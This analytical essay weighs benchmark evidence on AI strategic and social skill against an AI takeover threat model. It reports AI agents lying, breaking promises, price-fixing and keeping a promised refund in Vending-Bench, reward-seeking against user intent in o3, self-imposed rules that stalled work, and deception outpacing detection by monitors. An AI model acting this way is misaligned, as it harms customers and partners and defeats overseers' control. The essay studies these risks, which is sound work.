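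Ord and van der Weij could both be right if narrow training produces narrow skill and developers can broaden it by adding more kinds of task. But a strategy that works across many tasks need not involve social skill. The main example in this research is score-seeking, which means pursuing a high score from whatever grades the current task, regardless of instructions or side effects. If the graders are all programs that check proofs and code, a model could become excellent at guessing what they check and still have little idea what a legislator wants. Varied training would be more likely to build social skill if people or other agents determined many of the rewards.

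It is also unclear how reliably RL produces general strategies in practice. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of o3 from later in an RL run more often did what their grader would reward when this conflicted with what users or developers wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it is a reason not to assume that every RL run has the same result.

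### Do the scores share a common cause?

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden abilities that would explain why some test scores tend to rise together. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied it to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. If social tasks depended heavily on the same reasoning factor as mathematics, we would expect training in one to help with the other.

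That conclusion does not follow, because models differ in size and data as well as in their training on mathematics, and a large model with good data tends to do well at everything. Two scores can rise together across models even when a change in how a model reasons pushes them in opposite directions. In Gong and colleagues' study, ToMATO and ToMBench scores have a correlation of about 0.72 across nine models, yet in all five pairings the reasoning model did worse on ToMATO and better on ToMBench.

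### From quizzes to people

Famous tests also make transfer hard to measure, because models may have memorised the answers. Nearly every model that de Haan and colleagues tested got perfect scores on variations of the Sally-Anne test, the standard story about a moved object, and some mentioned this kind of test in their reasoning. If the copies of a model with and without maths and code training have both memorised the answers, they will score the same even if the training has made one much better with people. RL could also make a model better at recalling memorised answers, which would look like transfer even if its social reasoning had not improved.

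New questions would help, but they still wouldn't test most of what a strategist does. In a quiz, the model reads the whole story and answers questions about a character it never talks to. An AI working for the housing bill's sponsors would have to decide what to ask an undecided member, notice when she avoids the question and keep her trust for the next conversation. Inferring a counterpart's preferences hardly helped the models in Hua and colleagues' bargaining experiments, so a model that improves on quiz questions could easily be no better at real negotiation.

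Most of the controlled training above used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and much larger models may transfer skills differently. A larger model may be better at applying a method from mathematics to a negotiation, or it may already have learned the method and gain nothing from the training.

A more convincing test would have three copies of a larger base model negotiate with people: one with no further training, one with instruction training, and one with both instruction training and RL on maths and code. Detecting a rise in successful deals from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 negotiations per copy. If each negotiation lasted half an hour and participants earned $20 an hour, paying them would cost about $47,000 across all three copies. Olmo 3's developers have published versions from before and after its RL, so researchers could start with a rougher version of the test without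 training any models themselves.

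## Measuring AI play in negotiation, deception and crisis games

Games test strategy better than quizzes do because other players react to every move. But a model can win through luck, skill at arithmetic or a weak opponent, so a win rate means little unless the assessor knows how the game worked.

The choice of opponents probably matters most in measuring how well AI plays these games. Many recent tests match models against each other and rate them on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Elo predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, so a player rated 100 points above another should score about 64% of the available points. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026) rated 39 models this way, with separate tables for bargaining and for Lines of Action, a board game without any talk, which helps to show whether the best bargainers are simply the best calculators. But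 Elo ratings among models don't compare them with humans, and the ratings might not change at all if every model became much better at bargaining.

Win rates from a small number of games are also imprecise. If a model wins 10 games out of 20, the 95% margin of error on its win rate is 22 percentage points either way, and it takes 384 games to reduce that to 5 points.

Assessors also decide how players communicate. Private messages let a player promise the same territory to two rivals, which everyone would hear in a public debate. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), each side may send only one short sentence before it moves, which leaves little room for persuasion. Assessors can test how much the messages matter by turning them off and checking whether the same models still win.

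### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself.

On every turn, both models assess the situation, predict the rival's next move, announce an intention (the signal) and then choose an action, which need not match the signal. They choose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gives each option a value from −95 to 1,000 but shows the models only descriptions. Whichever side chose the higher option gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins outright. Nuclear-level moves also carry a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushes them one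 to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident is told it was unintended.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| All wins, excluding games against itself | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Actions within 50 points of the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
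| Forecasts within 50 points of the rival's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Games with a move at 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |

A value of 450 on the ladder is a limited nuclear strike on a military target. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached 450 or higher. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, although the count also includes two kinds of threat that rank above actual strikes. The 95% in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is instead the share of games in which both sides at least hinted at nuclear weapons. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned lesser moves by GPT-5.2 into the other two.

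Eight of the 30 options were concessions, including symbolic ones and surrender, and no model used any of them in 329 turns. The mildest move the models made, about 7% of the time, was to return all forces to their starting positions. The rival de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when there was a deadline. It was cautious in games without one and lost all of them to the other models, including three to Claude. With a deadline, the average value of its actions rose from 78 to 200, and it won all three games against Claude. In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won outright.

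If deadlines made no difference, a swing as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would still occur about 6% of the time. The deadline scenarios also described more desperate situations. In one, the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation", and in another, defeat means the end of the country's independence. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the situations. The safer conclusion is that a model that looks restrained in one crisis may not be restrained in another, which makes it hard to certify a model as peaceful after a few tests.

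### Skill or fluent talk?

The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning during these games, and much of it reads like the work of a good strategist. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. Claude noted that a rival might mistake one of its accidents for a deliberate plan. Payne concludes that the models deceive deliberately and reason well about what their rivals believe.

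Payne's numbers are weaker evidence of cunning than the prose suggests. The main evidence is that Claude kept its word when stakes were low and exceeded its signals when they were high. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the action was worth less than 200 points, but 60–70% of its bigger actions went beyond what it had announced. However, a gap of up to 50 points counts as a match, and all 11 conventional options fall between 3 and 100, so a leader who signals a border probe (50) and launches an all-out conventional war (100) counts as having kept its word. Higher on the scale, moving a single step usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting the results by action also exaggerates the pattern, because a very high action is more likely to exceed its signal simply by being high.

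The same 50-point margin makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are. A model that always predicted a border probe would be scored as correct whenever its rival chose any conventional option. It would help to know how accurate a model would be if it always predicted that its rival would repeat its last move.

One passage of the paper treats the signals as communication within the turn, but in the detailed description each side sees the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. If the detailed description is correct, a false signal cannot hide the move it accompanies. It can still shape a reputation, as can a threat about later turns, but this is a much weaker test of lying than a conversation would be.

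Like people, the models also sometimes failed to use what they had worked out. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it predicted only another threat and lost on that turn. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could judge its own uncertainty but had not used this to make better predictions.

The rules explain some of the aggression. Territory decides the winner, and the side that escalates further gains it, so a model that makes concessions falls behind unless its rival concedes as much. The prompts also contain repeated warnings about the consequences of backing down. None of Payne's 30 options is a trade, although a trade helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when the United States secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey in return for the Soviet Union withdrawing its own from Cuba.

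No people played under the same rules, so it is unclear whether Claude would have beaten an experienced diplomat, or even a simple program that always went one step above its rival's last move. The nearest human comparison Payne cites is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues. It gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive, which is some evidence about their temperament but little about their skill.

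I think the simulation is good evidence that models can discuss strategy fluently and act on some of it, but weak evidence about how they compare with good human strategists.

### Promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy tests negotiation more directly, because players talk before they move. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each of 12 models play France in 20 games against six copies of a small 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined years survived, territory held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored 40.6, and the weakest model scored 29.4.

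Scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Generally stronger models tended to play better, but the ratings account for only about 42% of the variation in scores. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest rating of the 12 models but outscored six of the others. Chatbot Arena also measures general appeal rather than coding, so the correlation doesn't directly test whether models that are better at programming are better at diplomacy. In a small counterexample from Payne's results, Claude Sonnet 4 won more games overall than GPT-5.2, although Sonnet was months older and weaker at programming.

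Instructions can matter as much as the model. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote a small model's prompt to demand attacks and discourage holding still, it went from winning three games in ten to winning nine in ten. A model may therefore score poorly because its prompt didn't tell it to play aggressively.

They also switched off the messages for the two best players. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages and by 0.65 with them. They suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to attack them. But the p-values they report imply a standard error of about 2.7 points on the difference between the two leads, so chance could easily explain the drop. Better evidence that calculation matters comes from a 2024 analysis that attributed the success of Meta's Cicero mainly to strategy rather than communication.

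People who negotiate more in Diplomacy tend to do better. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a model to label the tactics in messages from human games. Discussing concrete moves correlated most strongly with territory gained in the same game year (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). The labels correctly predicted whether a player would gain territory about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Players who are doing well may also have more to talk about, although eventual winners used more of these tactics even when they held the same amount of territory as losers.

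AI players often broke their promises in the games where Duffy and colleagues tracked this, at rates from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reported that the best models learned to lie and betray, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.5, almost as high as Kimi-K2, while breaking its promises much less often.

Some of these betrayals were probably mistakes. Models broke 66–76% of their promises to support another player's units, but they also often wrote support orders incorrectly. The count includes any failure to act, so it doesn't separate deliberate betrayal, which requires skill, from attempts to help an ally that failed because the order was wrong.

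The study also measured persuasion by having a model play Turkey, which every other country regarded as an enemy, and giving it one round of messages to improve relations. Lies worked 11% of the time and commands that falsely claimed to come from an administrator worked 31% of the time, while appeals to reason, empathy or fairness achieved very little. The targets were all copies of one small model, and few human diplomats would obey such a command.

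### Liars and lie detectors

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves. They eliminate a villager each night, and each day everyone debates and votes to remove a suspect. In early 2026 Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle added Werewolf and poker to Game Arena, where models already played chess. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all three rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. The same models were therefore best at both calculation and conversation, as one would expect if the skills overlap, but two models from one company are a small sample.

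Poker is a weaker test of social skill than its reputation suggests. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported a program that was superhuman at six-player poker. It bluffed by calculating how often a bluff would pay, and it never had to persuade anyone by talking.

A high win rate for wolves in the game Werewolf could mean that the models playing them lie well or that the villagers are gullible. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* partly addresses this ambiguity by rating seven models separately as wolves and as villagers, with ten matches for each pair. Ten matches are very few, and both ratings still depend on how good the other models are.

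*WOLF* (2025) measures lying and lie detection separately, and scores how confident players are in their suspicions as well as whether they are right. Accuracy alone can mislead, because with two wolves among eight players, a villager who trusts everyone is 75% accurate but identifies no wolves. *WOLF*'s guiding hypothesis is that deception improves faster than detection as models develop. In a 2025 study of 18 models playing a version of Among Us, in which impostors sabotage a crew and lie about it, Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found that models trained with RL were much better at producing deception than at detecting it.

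If newer models are also better at telling lies than at catching them, the case for using AI to guard against AI is weaker. But a monitor in a company could check an agent's claims against its records, while a villager in the game must rely mostly on conversation.

Models can also improve at deception between games without further training. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester whom the rules reward for deceiving the other players. Models kept written lessons from their own games, and DeepSeek-V3.1 built up notes on deception involving several layers of beliefs about others' beliefs. An AI that kept such notes about real colleagues could learn from each conversation without retraining.

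Comparing AI players with people is harder. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, and has a model read transcripts of human and AI games and guess who the mafia were. If the model does worse on the AI transcripts, the AI players may be better liars, or they may just write blander messages with fewer clues.

### Losing at Civilization

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could keep a plan going through the computer game Civilization VI. Each game can last more than 300 turns, and a player has to found cities, fund research, manage armies and watch for rivals who are about to win in one of six ways. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 played 23 games against the game's built-in opponents and won three.

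Individual moves could be sensible. For example, one agent detected an enemy near an undefended group of settlers, worked out that its archers could shoot without being hit, and attacked. But the models had trouble keeping track of the wider game. A model sees only the information it requests. The instructions advised checking every 20 turns whether anyone was close to winning, but the models checked every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the model never checked during that time.

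The models also often failed to carry out their own plans. Andrews and colleagues took 142 commitments from the models' diaries, such as founding a second city, and gave one point for each that the model carried out within ten turns and half a point for partial success. The three models with enough data scored between 48% and 66%. The measure does not distinguish forgetting a plan from sensibly dropping it, so some of the lost points may reflect good decisions. The study also does not show that checking more often would have saved any of the games.

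Still, this is the clearest evidence here of a gap between choosing a good next move and pursuing a goal for a long time. The gap may be easy to close. A simple program could show the model its rivals' progress every 20 turns and keep a list of unfinished plans, and Andrews and colleagues suggest testing such aids. If they fixed most of the problem, the weakness would offer little protection against takeover. At $31–229 a game, measuring a win rate to within 5 percentage points would cost about $12,000–88,000 per model, so cost need not prevent such tests.

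### What happens outside the game

A 300-turn game of Civilization takes two to eight hours, whereas the housing bill's opponents would have eight months to find the adviser's weaknesses. After most of these games, the AI players retain nothing unless someone saves it for them.

That means players lose little by betraying each other. Payne built in a memory for major betrayals, but it fades by about 15% a turn, so after ten turns a betrayal has a fifth of its original weight. A real legislator may hold a grudge for the rest of her career and warn her colleagues. A model that wins at Diplomacy by breaking half its promises could therefore find that nobody in a legislature will make a deal with it after the first vote.

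Real opponents can also change the rules. If the sponsors' AI adviser were winning too easily, the other side might postpone the vote, demand an inquiry or try to ban AI advisers. They would have jobs and reputations to lose, while a model faces no such loss if it starts a nuclear war in a simulation. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiation, accordingly warns that its results are not meant to guide real policy.

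Most of these omissions make the games easier than real politics, but some keep an AI from using its strengths. For example, Payne's ladder has no option for breaking into the rival's command network, which a superhuman hacker would probably try first.

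## Measuring AI judgment over long horizons: forecasting, business and research

Forecasters, shopkeepers and research directors all have to make choices before anyone can tell whether they are right, so tests of AI in these jobs resemble the housing campaign more than most games do. AI now forecasts about as well as the best human forecasters, but its record in business and in choosing research is much more uneven.

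### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters have to be compared with each other, because a raw score depends on how hard the questions were. The blogger Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that nobody deserves credit for predicting that the sun will rise. The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. In early 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions and ten professionals answered 99 of them, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

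Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots and combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast. On a yes-or-no question, this is the median. It picks the ten bots for the team by their results on the other questions, so a lucky run on the shared ones can't get a bot selected. If the bot team gave probability b to what happened and the professionals gave it h, the bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is

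100 × ln(b/h).

If the bots give 60% to an event that happens and the professionals give it 66%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.66) ≈ −9.5. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the bots give 1% to something that happens and the professionals give it 10%, the bots lose 230 points, which lowers their average over 99 questions by 2.3.

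Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score for each season.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

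A gap of 20 points means that the professionals typically assigned about 22% more probability to what happened, for example 61% when the bots said 50%. With a gap of 0.26 points, they would have said 50.1%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap 93.5% of the time. But that figure implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be modestly better.

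The best individual professionals are still ahead of the best individual bots. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. The strongest bots also add other steps to a language model's basic forecast. The spring winner, for example, ran several kinds of news search and combined repeated forecasts. That spring, for the first time, none of Metaculus's own simple bots finished in the top ten among bots.

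The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, gave AI a clearer win. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that an AI had won for the first time, and AFP reported that another AI came second. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) published standings from 20 August in which the leading bot had 661 points and the best human had 621. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

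The winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants has probably been lucky as well as skilled. Large fields also make serious participants look better than they are. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup. But only 54 of those people had answered most of the questions, and the bot ranked 33rd against them too.

### How good is parity?

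ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", Tetlock's name for the most accurate volunteers in his forecasting tournament. In July 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that by October, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and ordinary language models a little over 61.

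A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 on this scale, and a perfect one scores 100. Even superforecasters score closer to 50 than to 100. Harford's examples fit the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier penalty. By that formula, superforecasters have a penalty of about 0.097, compared with 0.138 for ordinary people and 0.25 for someone who always says 50%.

The comparison has two serious weaknesses. First, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for difficulty. Second, the scale of the index has changed. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the scores, found that the superforecasters' published index fell 4.7 points in four months for that reason alone.

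Some entrants may also be copying the current prediction-market price, which ForecastBench shows them on some questions and which is already a good forecast. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with market prices. It also objects that questions about Messi's goals or July temperatures are unlike the new geopolitical situations that worry governments. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable.

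In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They reasoned that such events are so unpredictable that trained people may already be near the limit of accuracy.

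The prediction has held so far, because the bot team has caught up with a human team without passing it. But it looks less likely to hold than when the gap was 20 points. If people are near the limit, the bots' score should settle around zero, and two close seasons are too few to show whether it has. With the spread of scores that Metaculus saw in spring, detecting a two-point lead would take about 650 shared questions, which is more than six seasons' worth even if every question were about geopolitics.

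Parity with human forecasters matters for the takeover argument even if AI never surpasses them. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), but anyone can ask an AI forecaster a new question immediately. Both the housing bill's sponsors and their opponents could get professional-quality forecasts for all 58 undecided or hostile members every morning.

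### Predicting events and choosing actions

Forecasting contests leave out much of a strategist's job. The organisers choose the questions, which usually resolve within a few months. Metaculus doesn't require bots in its main tournament to update their forecasts, so a bot can forecast once and never revise. An adviser on the housing bill would have to notice which questions matter, revise the forecasts as events unfold and decide what to do in response.

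Alexander explains the gap between forecasting an outcome and deciding what to do. An ordinary forecasting question asks whether a housing bill will pass, and a conditional one asks whether it will pass if its sponsors drop the rent cap. Even the conditional forecast can mislead the sponsors, because the probability could be low just because sponsors are more likely to drop the cap when they are already losing. To choose well, they need to know whether dropping the cap would make the bill more likely to pass, which is a causal question.

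About a year before Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander talked to in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

An AI could approximate a causal answer by making a conditional forecast for each combination of background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a person but might take an AI little work. Nobody has shown how well this works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Good results there would be the first decent evidence that AI's forecasting skill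 extends to choosing actions, though an AI could not practise on a real legislature by replaying its decisions.

Unprecedented events are also hard to forecast. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis) that year. A 5% forecast isn't necessarily wrong if the event happens, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. An AI planning a takeover would also have to forecast an unprecedented situation, and its good average on elections and car deliveries would be a poor guide to its accuracy there.

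### Running a shop

Business tests require an agent to act on its predictions and deal with the results. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash, and it was scored on its final net worth.

Each of these jobs is easy, but agents had trouble doing them reliably for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person in a single attempt. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Agents often misread a delivery date or forgot an order and then never recovered. One decided to close the business, saw that the daily fee was still being charged and tried to report this to the FBI. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the models'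 working memory filling up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, a large improvement in reliability. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Several stronger models have come out since February, so AI can now do at least this well.

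Opus 4.6 earned some of its money dishonestly. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and kept the money, lied to suppliers to get better prices and, in a version with competing agents, organised a price-fixing agreement. Like the tally of the housing vote, a one-year bank balance leaves out most later costs, which here could include lost customers and lawsuits.

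In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first trial, in spring 2025, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers.

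Newer models and better tools had mostly stopped the losses by December 2025. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures that made the agent check costs and delivery times before promising anything. An AI "chief executive" that supervised the shopkeeper helped less, because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine, reporters used forged board documents and persistent arguments to get its goods for free, and the machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

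Project Vend is better evidence about social competence than the simulation. The AI shopkeeper's customers worked in the same building, talked to it for weeks and learned how to manipulate it, much as hostile legislators would. It often gave in to polite requests. But these were models from 2025, and the customers took unusual pleasure in trying to fool them. A repeat with current models would show whether this weakness persists.

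### A good plan and poor taste

In November 2026, Mollick told a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before local governments asked for bids. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan.

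Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this by the end of a semester. The model estimated that its plan had a 20–40% chance of success. But Mollick stopped the test before the model took any customers' money, partly because the plan depended on some systems being easy to build later. He thought a few hours of human work a week might fill the gaps. The test is good evidence that the model can plan a small business, but it doesn't show whether the model can run one.

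The model's faults of taste were easier to see when Mollick asked it to turn a famously difficult 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden into something fun. It researched all 35 major works on the reading list and made no major factual errors that Mollick could find. But its first version was a dull course website with tests, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. It also explained the poems' rhythm and word choice confidently without considering what Auden had written about them. Each fault took minutes to fix once Mollick pointed it out, but the model hadn't noticed any of them.

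That is a serious limitation for an agent working alone, although Mollick wonders how much his vague instructions were to blame. A person can tell a website designer that the result is boring. An AI secretly preparing a takeover could hardly get such feedback from the people it was targeting, but it could ask another AI, which would help if that AI had better taste.

In a longer project, Mollick had a team of agents build 3D worlds, and they made 328 in two days. The quality was uneven, so he told them to stop making new ones and polish what they had. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on his tests, output then fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about a dozen. Mollick sent other agents to find out why, and they found that the team had built a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

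Procedures nearly stopped the work here, although they had rescued the shop in Project Vend. People chose the shop's procedures, but these agents wrote their own and couldn't tell when they had enough. In an eight-month campaign, judging when to stop preparing may matter as much as the quality of the preparation.

### Choosing what to research

In research, AI looks strongest when it can test its ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

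An agent that can measure a failure can keep testing fixes, so it needs little judgment about which one will work. If each fix has only a 5% chance of working, an agent that tries 60 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Human experts are valuable partly because they can skip most of the 60. This advantage is larger when each experiment takes a year than when experiments are quick and inexpensive.

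*TASTE* (August 2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests judgment without experiments. Models read pairs of proposals for AI safety research and choose the better one. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, and the researchers estimate that humans would agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

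Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the August result is barely distinguishable from guessing, and small differences between models mean very little. The gap to 77% is too large to dismiss as chance. Newer models showed no sign of closing it in the rerun, although Anthropic had found rapid improvement when models proposed the next step in a technical investigation. Seeing what to try next in a half-finished project may be much easier than judging which project deserves a year's work.

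But *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who disagree with each other nearly a quarter of the time and may follow the same fashions. A model with unusual but excellent taste would score badly. The only way to find out whether a model's choices were better than the experts' would be to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results. At $50,000 a project, 184 projects would cost $9.2 million, and the answer would come long after the models were obsolete.

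Mollick got a better result when he asked Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved problem in entrepreneurship research and write a paper on it. 新智元 reports that, on a first reading, he thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. That is still well short of the judgment of the best researchers, and a first reading favours fluent writing.

### What METR's time horizons measure

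METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle, and people often cite them as evidence about long-term planning. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

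p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours. If k were 1, the model would succeed at one in five tasks that take a person 48 hours.

These hours measure how long a person works and exclude any wait to find out whether the work succeeded. For a 12-hour programming task, that wait may be only the minute it takes to run the tests. Someone advising the housing bill's sponsors might do only 200 hours of work in eight months and spend the rest waiting for other people to act. A model with a 200-hour time horizon in software might still do that job badly.

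Automatic scoring can also miss faults that a person would notice. In a small METR study from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of its work was ready for the project to use. Newer models program far better, so the 38% is out of date. But work that passes a test may still not satisfy the person who wanted it, which is a reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of judgment.

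In its 2025 paper on time horizons, METR partly addressed this by rating tasks for "messiness", based on 16 features such as unclear goals, irreversible mistakes and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the rest. That counts against the idea that AI progress stops on messy tasks. But the average task had only about three of the 16 features and none had more than eight, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would involve between nine and 15. An eight-month campaign against organised opponents would probably involve at least as many of these features.

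## Measuring how well AI persuades people

Researchers have tested AI's persuasion on real people more thoroughly than any of its other social skills. Recent trials have involved more than 100,000 participants, and AI now changes opinions in short text conversations better than champion debaters do. This is strong evidence against the view that social skills are always hard to train, but a takeover would probably need kinds of influence that no trial has measured.

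Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI can win voters over to the housing bill. They ask 2,000 people to rate their agreement with the bill from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen half then discuss the bill with the AI, while the other half (the control group) chat with it about gardening. Everyone then rates the bill again. If the first group's average rises from 50 to 61 and the control group's from 50 to 51, the AI's effect is 10 points. The control group is needed because people often answer a little differently the second time, whatever they discussed. A third group that talks to a human persuader would show whether the AI does better than a person, and a survey months later would show how much of the effect lasts.

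An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a tenth of people moved from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides.

### AI against human persuaders

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 ten-minute debates with 900 people on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents saw personal details about the participant, such as age, education and politics. GPT-4 with those details raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81%, compared with a human without them. They also express this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, calculated as 1.812/(1 + 1.812). That figure excludes ties and is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded.

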